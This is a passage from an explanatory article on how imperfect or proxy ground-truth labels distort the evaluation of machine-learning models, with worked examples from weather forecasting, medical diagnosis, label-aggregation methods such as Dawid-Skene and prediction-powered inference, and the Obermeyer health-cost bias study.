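The left side is the error the test measures, and the first term on the right is the error users care about. The second term is the same for every forecast. The third lowers the measured error of any forecast that tends to err in the same direction as the reference, which is likely if the model was trained on the reference. Suppose the temperature in a valley is 10 °C, but the ERA5 value is 12 °C. A forecast of 12 is perfect against ERA5 and 2 degrees wrong in the valley. A forecast of 11 is 1 degree wrong against both, so it scores worse against ERA5 even though it is closer to the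 valley's actual temperature.

Results from northern Norway fit this pattern. *A Station-Based Evaluation of Machine Learning-based Weather Forecasting Models in Northern Norway* (Chen, Uebbing and colleagues, 2026) compared wind forecasts with seven years of readings from 12 stations. The root mean squared error (the square root of the average squared error) was 2.89 metres per second for ECMWF's physical forecast, 2.94 for GraphCast and 2.96 for FourCastNet 3, another learned model. Against ERA5, both learned models beat the physical one. The differences at the stations are small, and only the one between FourCastNet 3 and the physical forecast was statistically significant. FourCastNet 3 is probabilistic, and the study used a single random sample from it, which usually has a larger squared error than the average of many samples. In strong winds, FourCastNet 3 did best, though all three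 models underestimated the wind by about 5 metres per second.

*MAUSAM* (2025) tested learned models during the South Asian monsoon and found that their errors were 15 to 45 per cent larger when measured against 458 Indian weather stations than against ERA5. Part of this gap comes from the mismatch that Woodhouse described, because a station measures one point and a grid cell can cover hundreds of square kilometres. The choice of reference can also reverse conclusions about tropical cyclone forecasts. Messori and colleagues report that learned models generally predict the tracks well, but that assessments of their intensity forecasts may depend on whether the reference is ERA5 or the "best-track" records that specialists compile for each storm.

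The reference can determine which events are in the test. *Beyond the record* (2026) took weather records from ERA5 and counted how many later cases broke them, first using ERA5 values and then ECMWF's operational analysis.

| Record-breaking cases | ERA5 | Operational analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Heat | 5,129 | 3,514 |
| Cold | 1,665 | 2,275 |
| Wind | 2,971 | 5,838 |

Both columns use thresholds from ERA5, so systematic offsets between ERA5 and the operational analysis could explain some of the difference. If the operational analysis is slightly cooler, for example, it will show fewer heat records and more cold ones.

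The choice of reference also changed the ranking of models. Measured against the operational analysis, Google's WeatherNext 2 had a 31 per cent lower temperature error two days ahead than ECMWF's set of physical forecasts, while three models that used ERA5 for training and as their starting point had a 43 to 61 per cent higher error. WeatherNext 2 was trained partly on the operational analysis, although the models also differ in other ways. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (2026) found a related effect in the mountains, where the operational analysis contains temperature differences between peaks and valleys that ERA5 smooths out. Models that reproduce this detail clearly beat the physical forecast when scored against the operational analysis, but they lose most of their advantage when scored against ERA5, because the same detail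 then counts as error.

Some references make every forecast look better. *HealDA* (2026) presents a learned system that replaces data assimilation. Its developers scored three sets of humidity forecasts against HealDA's own output instead of ERA5, and all three scores improved as much as if the forecasts had been made 12 to 24 hours closer to the event. In the extreme case, the reference would always equal the long-term average, and a forecast of that average would score perfectly. The developers therefore recommend a common reference that does not come from machine learning.

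Some recent systems train on observations directly. *Skillful high-resolution weather forecasting independent of physical models* (2026) describes a regional system that uses no reanalysis. In *WeatherNext 3*, Rasp, Babenko and colleagues (2026) kept the analysis data but added readings from land stations, ships and buoys, and held out 5 per cent of the land stations for testing. In Google's own tests at held-out airport stations, the model's short-range temperature forecasts had errors up to 30 per cent lower than WeatherNext 2's and up to 40 per cent lower than those of ECMWF's physical forecasts.

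Rasp and colleagues used three references for rain because none is perfect. The error fell by up to 60 per cent against IMERG, a global satellite product, by up to 30 per cent against US radar data, and by up to 10 per cent against rain gauges. These figures are not strictly comparable, because the gauge figure covers 24-hour totals and the others cover 6-hour totals. IMERG was also among the model's training targets, so the 60 per cent figure probably overstates the improvement. WeatherNext 3 produces one rain forecast that imitates IMERG and another that imitates a different satellite-based estimate. The first did better than the second against IMERG but worse against radar.

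Because the model was trained on station observations, it developed strong biases in the Andes and the Himalayas, where stations are rare. Rasp and colleagues reduced these biases by adding "pseudo-stations", 2,000 random locations per hour with values from ERA5 or ECMWF's forecasts. This did not worsen the scores at held-out stations. But those stations could hardly have revealed the original biases, because they were a random sample of networks with the same gaps.

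Such gaps help explain why researchers still use ERA5 as a reference. *Multimodal Spatiotemporal Atmospheric Data Assimilation with Latent Video Flow-matching* (2026) acknowledges that station readings are closer to the truth at the stations' locations, but evaluates its global results against ERA5. According to *Benchmarking Generative Models*, some studies go further and discard station readings that disagree with ERA5. These studies use a model-based estimate to screen ground measurements, reversing the 1960s idea that researchers should use ground measurements to check remote estimates.

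### Are ground truths constructed or found?

Several scholars conclude that ground truths are human constructions. Jaton, who spent 30 months working within AI teams, argues in *Ground Truths Are Human Constructions* (Issues in Science and Technology) that ground truth datasets define what an algorithm is supposed to do and reflect the culture of the people who made them. Kang (2023), in *Ground Truth Tracings (GTT)*, reached a similar view after interviewing people who build systems that analyse voices. Kang calls making ground truth a form of "intentional biasing" because it fixes in advance which outcomes a system can produce. Högberg and colleagues add that a model's reliability is always "situated", meaning it holds only in a given context. They recommend building several ground truths for the same problem and comparing the results, much as Rasp and colleagues did for rain.

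Högberg and colleagues also set out four opposing views, though they name nobody who holds them. One is that these datasets are the best available representations of natural facts. They reply that different choices would have produced a different dataset, which is true but doesn't show that all the alternatives are equally good. Whether a crater formed recently does not depend on which images an archive holds, which is why the "fresh" label can be wrong. People construct the label and choose the question, but once the question is precise enough, the answer may not be up to them. Woodhouse's exception for crops rests on the same idea.

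The disagreements among radiologists are strong evidence against treating experts as oracles who are always right, or as neutral sensors. Högberg and colleagues also argue against the hope that more data, or more kinds of data, will solve the problem, because no amount of data removes the underlying choices. More data of the same kind would leave the gap between m and m* unchanged, but new kinds of data can narrow it. For instance, earlier images of more of Mars would correct some of the crater labels. Högberg and colleagues accept that documenting all these choices takes some work, but they reject the objection that it takes too much, because they consider it necessary if people are to use the data properly.

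### Accuracy when the true value is unknown

Tal offers a way to keep the idea of a true value without assuming that any dataset contains it. Metrology, the science of measurement, defines accuracy as closeness to the true value of a quantity as defined, rather than as agreement with labels. Metrologists regard that value as unknowable, so they estimate how far their instruments deviate from it and state the remaining uncertainty.

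Tal's main example is the second, the unit of time. It is officially defined as the duration of 9,192,631,770 periods of the radiation from a particular transition in an undisturbed caesium-133 atom. No atom in a laboratory is undisturbed, because gravity, magnetic fields, heat and other atoms all have some effect. More than a dozen atomic clocks around the world serve as primary standards, and they tick at slightly different rates. Metrologists don't treat any of them as perfectly accurate, so they model each clock and experiment on it to estimate its deviation from the ideal. For example, they vary the density of the caesium atoms and use the results to predict how the clock would tick at zero density. The uncertainty of that prediction becomes part of the clock's stated uncertainty.

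Suppose a laboratory calibrates an ordinary clock against a standard clock that gains an estimated 2 units a day, give or take 1. If the two clocks agree exactly, label-matching gives the ordinary clock an error of zero. A metrologist would instead report that it gains about 2 units a day, with an uncertainty of at least 1.

The same approach works for forecasts when the error in the reference is known to be random and unrelated to the forecast's own error. The third term in the equation above is then zero, and the label's squared error can be subtracted. Suppose a wind forecast has a root mean squared error of 2.9 metres per second against station readings. If mismatch and instrument noise give those readings a typical error of 1.5, the forecast's error against the target is √(2.9² − 1.5²), or about 2.5. If the readings' error could be anywhere from 1 to 2, the forecast's error could be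 anywhere from 2.1 to 2.7.

This subtraction would fail if a model trained on ERA5 were also evaluated against ERA5, because their errors are related. Metrologists can also use physical theory to work out how a clock deviates from the ideal, but nothing comparable exists for a supervisor's review or a hospital's diagnosis codes. Tal acknowledges that the analogy has limits, and argues separately that many medical targets concern what would have happened under different care, which no label records.

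## How can a model be trained and scored when the true answer cannot be observed?

The true answer to a prediction sometimes becomes known only later, and sometimes never. When it is never known, researchers without the kind of physical theory that metrologists have for clocks must estimate the errors in their labels from other evidence. They can use disagreements between several imperfect labels, or a small sample that experts have checked more carefully.

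### What an imperfect reference does to a score

A reference standard is a procedure, such as a biopsy or an expert panel, whose results people treat as correct. Current reporting guidance recommends this term over "ground truth" when labels can be uncertain, according to *Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification of Breast-Cancer Pathology AI Agreement* (2026).

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 patients have a disease, and that the reference standard has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95. It detects 90 of the 100 ill patients and wrongly lists 45 of the 900 healthy ones. A perfect model flags exactly the 100 ill patients. Scoring it against the reference gives these counts:

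| | Reference positive | Reference negative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model flags (all ill) | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Model does not flag (all healthy) | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

The model flags 90 of the 135 patients whom the reference lists as ill, so its apparent sensitivity is 90/135, or 0.67. The other 45 are healthy patients whom the reference wrongly lists as ill, and their number depends on how common the disease is. The apparent sensitivity would be 0.95 if half of the patients were ill, but 0.15 if only one in a hundred were. A perfect model could therefore seem to fail when it moves from a specialist clinic to general screening, although neither the model nor the reference has changed.

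A second model that reproduces the reference exactly would miss 10 ill patients and flag 45 healthy ones, but its apparent sensitivity and specificity would both be 1.00, so it would score higher than the perfect model. *TRIAGE*, a set of recommendations for assessing clinical AI, warns that a similar problem can affect particular groups. If doctors have underdiagnosed a disease in one group, a model that misses the same cases will look accurate for that group.

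Even a small share of wrong labels matters when models are good. *A Novel Method to Evaluate Models on Unreliable, Noisy and Inconsistent Labels* (Randall and Heisenberg, 2026) cites an estimate that, on average, at least 3.3 per cent of the labels in ten popular benchmarks are wrong. If there are two classes and 1 per cent of the test labels are wrong at random, a model with a true error rate of 6 per cent has a measured error rate of 0.06 × 0.99 + 0.94 × 0.01, or 6.9 per cent.

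Anyone who knows the reference's sensitivity and specificity can undo part of this damage. In the example, the reference lists 13.5 per cent of patients as ill. That share equals 0.90p + 0.05(1 − p), where p is the true prevalence, so p = (0.135 − 0.05)/0.85 = 0.10. But measuring the reference's errors seems to require a better reference.

### Estimating readers' errors from their disagreements

In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (1979), Dawid and Skene offered a way to estimate how often each reader is wrong, even if nobody knows the right answer to any case. Their method has several readers judge the same cases and uses the pattern of their agreements.

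Suppose three doctors read each patient's scan and say whether the disease is present. Write π for the prevalence, s₁, s₂ and s₃ for the doctors' sensitivities, and c₁, c₂ and c₃ for their specificities. The model assumes that, once the patient's true state is fixed, the doctors make their mistakes independently. The probability that the first two say "yes" and the third says "no" is then

P(yes, yes, no) = π s₁ s₂ (1 − s₃) + (1 − π)(1 − c₁)(1 − c₂) c₃.

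The first term covers ill patients and the second covers healthy ones. With a prevalence of 10 per cent, sensitivities of 0.8 and specificities of 0.9, the first term is 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.0128 and the second is 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.0081. Bayes' rule gives the probability that such a patient is ill as 0.0128/(0.0128 + 0.0081), or about 0.61. A majority vote would simply record the patient as ill. For 1,000 patients, the expected results are:

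| Doctors who say "yes" | Patients | Really ill | Probability of illness | Share of votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 52 | 51 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 63 | 38 | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 228 | 10 | 0.04 | 0.33 |
| 0 | 657 | 1 | 0.001 | 0.00 |

In practice, researchers see only the first two columns, broken down by doctor. They don't know the prevalence or the error rates, and they need those to calculate the probabilities. Expectation-maximisation (EM) solves this circular problem by alternating between the two:

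1. Give each patient a provisional probability of illness, such as the share of doctors who said "yes".
2. Treat these probabilities as fractions of a patient, so that someone at 0.67 counts as 0.67 of an ill patient and 0.33 of a healthy one. The prevalence is the average probability. A doctor's sensitivity is the fraction of the ill total to which that doctor said "yes", and the specificity is the fraction of the healthy total to which that doctor said "no". This is the maximisation step.
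3. Put these figures into Bayes' rule to get a new probability for each patient. This is the expectation step.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the figures stop changing.

For the counts in the table, the first pass through step 2 gives a prevalence of 0.17, sensitivities of 0.62 and specificities of 0.92. Step 3 then raises the probability for patients with two "yes" votes from 0.67 to 0.84 and lowers it for those with one from 0.33 to 0.22. Further rounds slowly bring the estimates to the values that produced the counts, which are a prevalence of 0.10, sensitivities of 0.80 and specificities of 0.90.

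This works only with enough doctors. Three doctors can produce eight patterns of yes-or-no answers, whose shares must add up to 1, so the data provide seven free numbers. There are also seven unknowns: the prevalence and two error rates for each doctor. Two doctors provide only three numbers for five unknowns. Even with three doctors, swapping "ill" and "healthy" throughout gives a second solution that fits equally well, so researchers have to assume that doctors say "yes" more often for ill patients than for healthy ones.

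The formula is what Guerdan and colleagues call a measurement model, and it can also help to train a prediction model. *Learning From Crowds* (Raykar and colleagues, 2010) describes one way to do this, replacing the single prevalence π with the model's own prediction for each patient. Step 2 then retrains the model on the current probabilities, and step 3 combines its prediction with the doctors' answers. If the model gives a patient a probability of 0.5 from the inputs alone, two "yes" votes and one "no" raise it to 0.93, compared with the 0.61 obtained using π. With enough data, f(X) can approach m*(X), the best predictor of the target, provided the doctors' mistakes don't depend on the inputs.

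STAPLE is a similar method for outlining objects in images, where every pixel needs a label. Developers often merge several experts' outlines by keeping the pixels that any, most or all of them marked. STAPLE instead estimates each expert's sensitivity and specificity and weights the outlines accordingly. *A Survey on Deep Learning for Skin Lesion Segmentation* (2022) describes the method as very influential.

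### Two tests in two populations

Medical and veterinary researchers often have only two tests to compare. Hui and Walter showed in 1980 that applying both tests to two populations can supply the missing information. *Comparison of Two Rift Valley Fever Serological Tests in Cameroonian Cattle Populations* sets out the design. In each population, the probability that both tests are positive is

P(+, +) = s₁ s₂ p + (1 − c₁)(1 − c₂)(1 − p),

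where p is that population's prevalence. Similar formulas cover the other three combinations of results. One population gives three free numbers for five unknowns. The second adds three numbers but only one unknown, its own prevalence, which makes six of each.

The count works only if the tests have the same sensitivity and specificity in both populations, the prevalence differs, and the tests err independently given the animal's true state. If the prevalence is the same, the second population gives the same three numbers as the first. *Sensitivity and specificity of human point-of-care circulating cathodic antigen (POC-CCA) test* describes this problem in a study of schistosomiasis, a parasitic disease, in African livestock. The researchers planned to treat live animals and animals at abattoirs as two populations, but the observed prevalence was similar in both. They therefore combined the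 two groups and used prior assumptions about one test's accuracy to make up for the missing information. This is a reasonable solution, but the results then depend partly on those assumptions.

### When errors are correlated

Both methods treat agreement as evidence of accuracy, which makes sense only if the readers have no other reason to agree. Suppose the first two doctors trained together and always give the same answer. Their two "yes" votes then count as one, against the third doctor's "no", and the probability of illness falls from 0.61 to 0.016/(0.016 + 0.081), or about 0.16.

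The Dawid-Skene model would not detect the problem, because it can fit these doctors' answers perfectly by assuming that the first two never make a mistake. It would then estimate the prevalence at 17 per cent, the share of patients to whom those two say "yes", and the third doctor's sensitivity at only 0.43, although all three doctors are equally good. The Hui-Walter design fails in the same way. If two tests have the same error rates as the doctors and always agree, then in populations with prevalences of 10 and 40 per cent, the best fit is two perfect tests and prevalences of 17 and 38 per cent. The design estimates six unknowns from six numbers, which leaves no data to check the fit.

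Less extreme correlations are common, because tests often work in similar ways, and a severe case is easier for every test to detect. Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones (2024), in *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*, simulated four tests, two of which had correlated errors among ill patients. They generated 1,000 datasets for each of 504 combinations of prevalence, accuracy, sample size and correlation, and fitted a model that assumed independence. The model typically overestimated the sensitivities of the correlated tests, with a median bias of 0.094, and sometimes by as much as 0.4. It also underestimated the prevalence and the specificities of the other two tests.

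Four tests produce 15 free numbers for nine unknowns, so in principle the extra six can reveal a poor fit. The usual checks detected a problem in 65 to 74 per cent of datasets, but they were bad at finding the cause. The most common check, a plot of the correlations that the model leaves unexplained, identified the correlated pair of tests only 12 per cent of the time. It wrongly pointed to the two uncorrelated tests 65 per cent of the time, which would have led a researcher who trusted it to add a correction to the wrong pair.

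Knowledge of how the tests work is a better guide to whether their errors are correlated. *Application of Bayesian modeling for diagnostic assays of Mycobacterium avium subsp. paratuberculosis* compares four tests for a bacterial infection in sheep and goats. Two of them measure the same biological process, so the researchers decided in advance to allow the errors of those two to be correlated. This is harder to judge for people who read medical images. Radiologists share textbooks, training and images, so their agreement may reflect how easy a tumour is to see, and *Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification* warns that such shared detectability "is not biological truth".

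### Correcting cheap labels with a small checked sample

If experts can check some cases properly, accuracy does not have to be inferred from agreement. Suppose a company wants to know how often its chatbot answers correctly. A cheap rater, such as a crowd worker or a language model, marks 80 per cent of 10,000 answers as correct. Experts then check another 200 randomly chosen answers from the same source, which the rater has also marked. The rater's figure for these 200 is 6 percentage points too high, so the corrected estimate is 74 per cent.

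Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, develop this idea for averages, quantiles and regression coefficients. Write Y for the cheap label, and let the expert's verdict stand in for Y*. With N cheaply labelled cases and n checked ones, the estimate of an average is

(average of Y over the N cases) − (average of Y − Y* over the n checked cases).

Survey statisticians have long called this the difference estimator. The second average estimates the average error in the rater's labels, whatever its cause, so the method does not require an explanation of the rater's mistakes. The standard error is √(Var(Y)/N + Var(Y − Y*)/n).

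Suppose that, among the 200 checked answers, the rater passed 16 that the experts rejected and rejected 4 that the experts passed. The difference of 12 out of 200 gives the 6 points. Var(Y) is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, and Var(Y − Y*) is 20/200 − 0.06² = 0.0964. The standard error is √(0.16/10,000 + 0.0964/200), or 2.2 percentage points, and the 95 per cent confidence interval is 74 per cent plus or minus 4.4 points.

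The 200 expert verdicts alone would give a margin of plus or minus 6.1 points. Matching the narrower combined interval without the rater would take about 386 expert checks, so the rater's labels saved roughly 186. The 10,000 rater labels alone would give 80 per cent plus or minus 0.8 points, a narrow interval that lies well away from 74. Nearly all the remaining uncertainty in the combined estimate comes from the 200 checked cases, so a million rater labels would barely narrow its interval, but 800 expert checks would roughly halve it.

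A bad rater can make the estimate less precise. Suppose the rater had passed 40 answers that the experts rejected and rejected 28 that the experts passed. The average difference is still 6 points, but the interval widens to plus or minus 8.1, so the company would have done better to ignore the rater. *PPI++* (2023) fixes this by giving the rater's verdicts a weight, λ, calculated from the data. At λ = 1 the estimate is the one above, and at λ = 0 it uses the expert verdicts alone. Here λ would be close to zero, because the rater passes incorrect answers almost as often as correct ones (77 per cent against 81 per cent).

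The basic method also requires a rater that was not trained on the checked cases. Otherwise its errors on them will be unusually small and the correction will be too weak. *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) is for teams that have only one small labelled set and need it both to train the rater and to correct it. The team trains several versions of the rater, each on part of the set, and measures each version's error on the part left out of its training.

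The correction applies to an average, so it shows that about 74 per cent of the answers are correct but not which ones, and it may be wrong for a subgroup. If the rater scores answers too highly only on medical questions, the company needs enough checked medical questions to detect this. The experts' mistakes also carry over into the estimate.

Prediction-powered inference needs new expert checks in every round of evaluation. *HERO* (Ruan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) addresses the case where a company has expert labels only from earlier rounds. The method first uses EM to estimate each cheap labeller's sensitivity and specificity from the old data. It fixes the old expert labels at their known values, which prevents EM from converging on wrong estimates of who is reliable. It then holds those error rates constant and finds the prevalence that best explains the new answers. A second step reduces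 random variation by adjusting for features that both rounds share. For example, it allows for new prompts that happen to be harder than the old ones.

One of the tests used a technology company's evaluations of computer-generated 3D objects. The seven cheap labellers' rates of agreement with the experts ranged from below 0.4 to above 0.8.

| Method | Estimated defect rate | Typical error (root mean squared) |
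|---|---|---|
| Expert labels | 24% | |
| Majority vote | 11% | 13 points |
| Dawid-Skene, new data only | 12% | 12 points |
| HERO | 29% | 8 points |

The poor result for Dawid-Skene shows that the method may gain little from disagreements alone when there are few cases and some labellers are bad. HERO did better, but its average error of 5 points could still exceed the difference between two versions of a product. HERO also relies on labellers making the same kinds of mistakes as before, and on their errors being independent.

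### Scoring at a coarser resolution

Sometimes nobody can check even a sample of the labels, but people know roughly where they are wrong. Randall and Heisenberg trained a model to predict flooding from rainfall and terrain, using labels that annotators drew from satellite images. Where cloud hid the ground, the annotators marked no flood. The model predicted flooding in those places, probably correctly, but each of those predictions counted as an error.

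Adaptive Resolution Label Aggregation (ARLA) divides a map into patches. In both the label and the prediction, a patch counts as flooded if the share of its pixels marked as flooded reaches a chosen threshold. A missing strip of flood along the edge of a cloud therefore does not change the result, as long as the rest of the patch contains enough marked water. For a flood in Emilia-Romagna, Italy, in May 2023, using patches of 256 × 256 pixels and a threshold of 2.5 per cent raised the model's positive predictive value from 0.52 to 0.80.

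The rise doesn't prove that 0.80 is the right figure, because the model gets credit for placing water anywhere in the right patch. That makes the task easier, as merging 14 types of Martian terrain into five did. Two small examples for which Randall and Heisenberg had corrected the labels provide better evidence. ARLA's scores came within 0.03 and 0.02 of the scores on the corrected labels. Ignoring all the pixels near a boundary came almost as close, but in one example it did so by discarding the area that contained the model's real mistake. In both examples, Randall and Heisenberg had matched the settings to the size of a known labelling error, which other users often won't know.

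### Cases with no single right answer

All these methods assume that each case has one true answer. In some fields that assumption is doubtful, or at least nobody can confirm it. *Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations* (2025) notes that in dermatology even examining tissue under a microscope, which doctors treat as the gold standard, produces only moderate agreement.

Rikhye (2024), in *Closing the AI generalization gap by adjusting for dermatology condition distribution differences*, sorted cases by how far a panel of three dermatologists agreed. An answer counted as correct if its first three diagnoses included the reference diagnosis. In one of the two datasets, when the panel was unanimous, the model was correct in 82 per cent of cases and dermatologists in 92 per cent. When all three panel members disagreed, the figures were 63 and 62 per cent. This could mean that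 the model matches dermatologists on hard cases, but it could equally mean that the reference for those cases is too uncertain to reliably show that dermatologists are better. In the other dataset, dermatologists still did better on the hard cases, with 73 per cent correct against the model's 62 per cent.

Choosing one label for a disputed case can make a model look more accurate than it is. Suppose the evidence for each of 100 patients supports eczema at 60 per cent and psoriasis at 40 per cent, and the dataset labels them all "eczema". A model that always says "eczema" scores 100 per cent, but if the percentages are right, it misdiagnoses about 40 of the patients. Stutz and colleagues examined this problem in *Evaluating medical AI systems in dermatology under uncertain ground truth* (2025). Högberg and colleagues describe the risk that ambiguous annotation could lead developers to overestimate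 accuracy and so endanger patients.

*Conformal prediction under ambiguous ground truth* (2023) measures a related effect on 1,949 dermatology cases and 419 possible conditions. Conformal prediction returns a set of possible answers instead of one, and uses labelled cases to make the sets large enough to include the correct answer at a chosen rate. Several dermatologists had ranked the likely conditions in each case, and the researchers converted the rankings into weights that add up to 1. When they used only the top-ranked condition to choose the size of the sets, the sets covered 62 per cent of the weight on average, less than intended. In the eczema example, a set containing only eczema counts as fully correct, although it leaves out a diagnosis with a weight of 40 per cent.

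One remedy is to use labels that record how much the experts disagree. *The problem with the ‘truth’* recommends this for endometriosis, where scans, surgical reports and tissue samples often conflict. If two of three radiologists see signs of the disease, the label becomes 0.67 instead of 1. *Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations* describes versions of AUROC and other measures that accept such labels. The choice of label can change which model scores better. If one model predicts 1 for this case and another predicts 0.67, their squared errors are 0 and 0.11 against the majority label, but 0.33 and 0.22 when averaged over the three radiologists' answers.

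However, the share of doctors who vote "yes" is not necessarily the probability that a patient is ill. In the earlier example with three doctors, a patient with one "yes" vote had a 33 per cent vote share but only a 4 per cent chance of being ill. When the target is a fact, such as whether a tumour is present, the votes are evidence, and their weight depends on the doctors' error rates. The vote share is close to what users want to know if the target is opinion itself, such as how many readers would find a comment offensive, provided the raters resemble those readers. Plank (2022) calls such differences between raters "human label variation".

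Disagreement between annotators can be evidence about the thing they are labelling. Abhishek, Kawahara and Hamarneh (2025), in *What Can We Learn from Inter-Annotator Variability in Skin Lesion Segmentation?*, compared outlines that several people had drawn around the same skin lesions. The amount of overlap between outlines was associated with whether the lesion was malignant, probably because cancers often have irregular edges. The researchers could also predict the overlap from the image, with an average error of 0.108 on a scale from 0 to 1. Merging each lesion's outlines into one would have removed this information from the labels.

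Soft labels still depend on who gives them. *Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification* cites a recent breast-pathology study in which the measured accuracy of AI systems depended heavily on who sat on the reference panel. A practical response is to score the model against several plausible panels and report the range.

### How many fresh labels an evaluator needs

Even good labels may be useless for testing if the model has already learned from them. This is a growing problem for models whose training data include much of the internet. In *Toward a Theory of Evaluability*, Talwar (2026) asks what an evaluator can establish about a model when its developer may have seen the test cases.

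A standard result limits how many fresh labels an evaluator needs to estimate an average score between 0 and 1. To get within α of the true average, with a probability of at most δ of missing by more, the evaluator needs at most a constant times ln(1/δ)/α² labelled cases. With a 5 per cent chance of failure, about 2,050 cases are enough for a margin of 3 percentage points, and about 18,400 for a margin of 1 point. The number doesn't depend on the size of the model or on how many different inputs exist, and fewer cases are needed if the error rate is close to zero.

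Talwar proves that, without fresh cases, an evaluator who sees only a model's outputs on the test set can score it accurately only if a small number of distinct inputs account for most of those the model will receive. The proof compares two models that have both memorised the test answers, one of which is right on every other input and the other wrong. Their outputs on the test set are identical, so no calculation from those outputs can tell them apart. The difference between their true scores is the probability that a new input was not in the test set.

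If users mostly repeat the same questions, that probability is small. In Talwar's example, many people ask a transit agency's chatbot for the price of a monthly pass. A correct answer to that question still counts if the model memorised it, and removing the question from the test because it appears online would make the test less realistic. But even then, the evaluator may need about k/α² cases instead of 1/α², where k is the number of common inputs.

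Fresh inputs without labels help only in special cases. An evaluator can ask the model new questions but can't tell from the answers alone whether they are right. Talwar shows that, for some mathematical functions with a known structure, an evaluator can detect errors by combining old labels with the model's answers to fresh inputs and checking for inconsistencies. Whether this extends to tasks such as diagnosis or conversation is an open question. The impossibility result also allows for a developer who tries to deceive the evaluator, and ordinary developers may be easier to test.

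The theory assumes the labels are correct, and Talwar explicitly leaves aside whether a test measures what its users think it measures. In the first example above, the perfect model agreed with the reference for 945 of the 1,000 patients. An evaluator with 2,050 new labels from that reference could expect an accuracy estimate within 3 percentage points of 94.5 per cent, although the model's true accuracy is 100 per cent.

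## What goes wrong when the label is a stand-in for the outcome that matters?

A proxy label records something other than the target, so it can mislead even when it is recorded without error. For example, an insurer knows exactly what it paid for a patient's care, but a model that predicts this amount perfectly may still be wrong about how ill the patient is.

### The measurement step and the prediction step

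Guerdan and colleagues separate measurement from prediction. Developers first choose a formula that estimates the target from their records, then train a model to predict the formula's result. The formula can combine several labels, inputs and past decisions, but often it sets the target equal to one label. Held-out data can test only the prediction step, so developers need other evidence to check the formula, such as other records that should reflect the target.

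Outcome measurement error is a systematic difference between the target and the label. Suppose a company uses supervisors' ratings as its label for job performance. If the errors in the ratings are random and average zero among employees with the same inputs, m equals m*. But if supervisors rate part-time staff a point too low, m is a point too low for those employees.

Social scientists call a measure reliable if it gives consistent results, and say it has construct validity if it measures what it is supposed to measure. Guerdan and colleagues compare poor reliability to statistical variance and poor validity to bias. A label can be reliable without being valid, since the supervisors might all misjudge the part-time staff in the same way.

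### A health algorithm that predicted costs

Many US health systems run care-management programmes, which give patients with complex needs extra attention from nurses and extra primary care appointments. The programmes are expensive, so health systems use algorithms to choose the patients. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined a widely used commercial algorithm in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*. By industry estimates, such algorithms assess about 200 million people in the United States each year.

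Obermeyer and colleagues studied a commercial algorithm with access that outside researchers rarely get. They had its inputs, predictions and label, as well as the patients' medical records. The data covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary care patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The inputs came from the previous year's insurance claims and included age, sex, diagnoses, procedures, medications and costs, but not race. The label was total medical spending in the following year. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile of risk for the programme, and asked the doctors of those above the 55th to consider enrolling them.

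The algorithm treated the two groups almost equally when measured against its label, later cost. At the median risk score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. In the top 5 per cent, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. Checking the scores only against later costs would therefore have revealed little sign of racial bias. Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2021) argue in *On the Inequity of Predicting A While Hoping for B* that this makes bias from a mismeasured proxy harder to detect than other kinds.

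According to their medical records, Black patients at the 97th percentile of the score had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, and White patients had 3.8. Laboratory results and vital signs also showed that, at equal scores, Black patients had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia, and higher cholesterol. Their systolic blood pressure was 5.7 mmHg higher, and their HbA1c, a measure of blood sugar over recent months, was 0.6 percentage points higher. Using earlier clinical research, Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that the blood pressure gap implies a 7.6 per cent difference in mortality, and the HbA1c gap a 30 per cent difference.

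This happened because the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 less per year on average. They had lower costs for inpatient surgery and outpatient specialists, but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis. All the patients had insurance, so lack of insurance can't explain the difference. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest other causes, such as transport, work and childcare, discrimination, and distrust of doctors, but their data can't separate them. Whatever the cause, a model that predicts spending accurately for both groups will understate how ill Black patients are.

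The count of chronic conditions is also a label, and it includes only diagnosed conditions. Black patients had fewer outpatient visits than White patients (4.3 a year against 4.9), so doctors may have missed more of their conditions. If so, the real gap in health would be wider than the measured gap.

The study is best known for its estimate that removing the bias would raise the Black share of patients selected automatically from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. This figure comes from a simulation, not a retrained model. The simulation compared White patients above the 97th percentile with Black patients below it, and swapped them whenever the Black patient had more chronic conditions, until the patients at the threshold were equally ill. The swaps used conditions recorded during the year the algorithm was predicting, which would not be available to a real model. They also never brought in a sicker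 White patient from below the threshold. A real model would therefore probably produce a smaller change.

Obermeyer and colleagues tested this by training three models of their own on the same inputs, changing only the label. The first predicted total costs, the second "avoidable" costs from emergency visits and hospital stays, and the third the number of active chronic conditions. The table describes the 3 per cent of held-out patients that each model ranked as highest risk.

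| Training label | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the label from total costs to chronic conditions nearly doubled the Black share, from 14.1 to 26.7 per cent. The 26.7 per cent figure is a better guide than 46.5 per cent to what a new label could achieve. The models' predictions were highly correlated, and each model predicted the other models' labels reasonably well, so developers could hardly have learned from overall measures of accuracy that the choice of label mattered so much.

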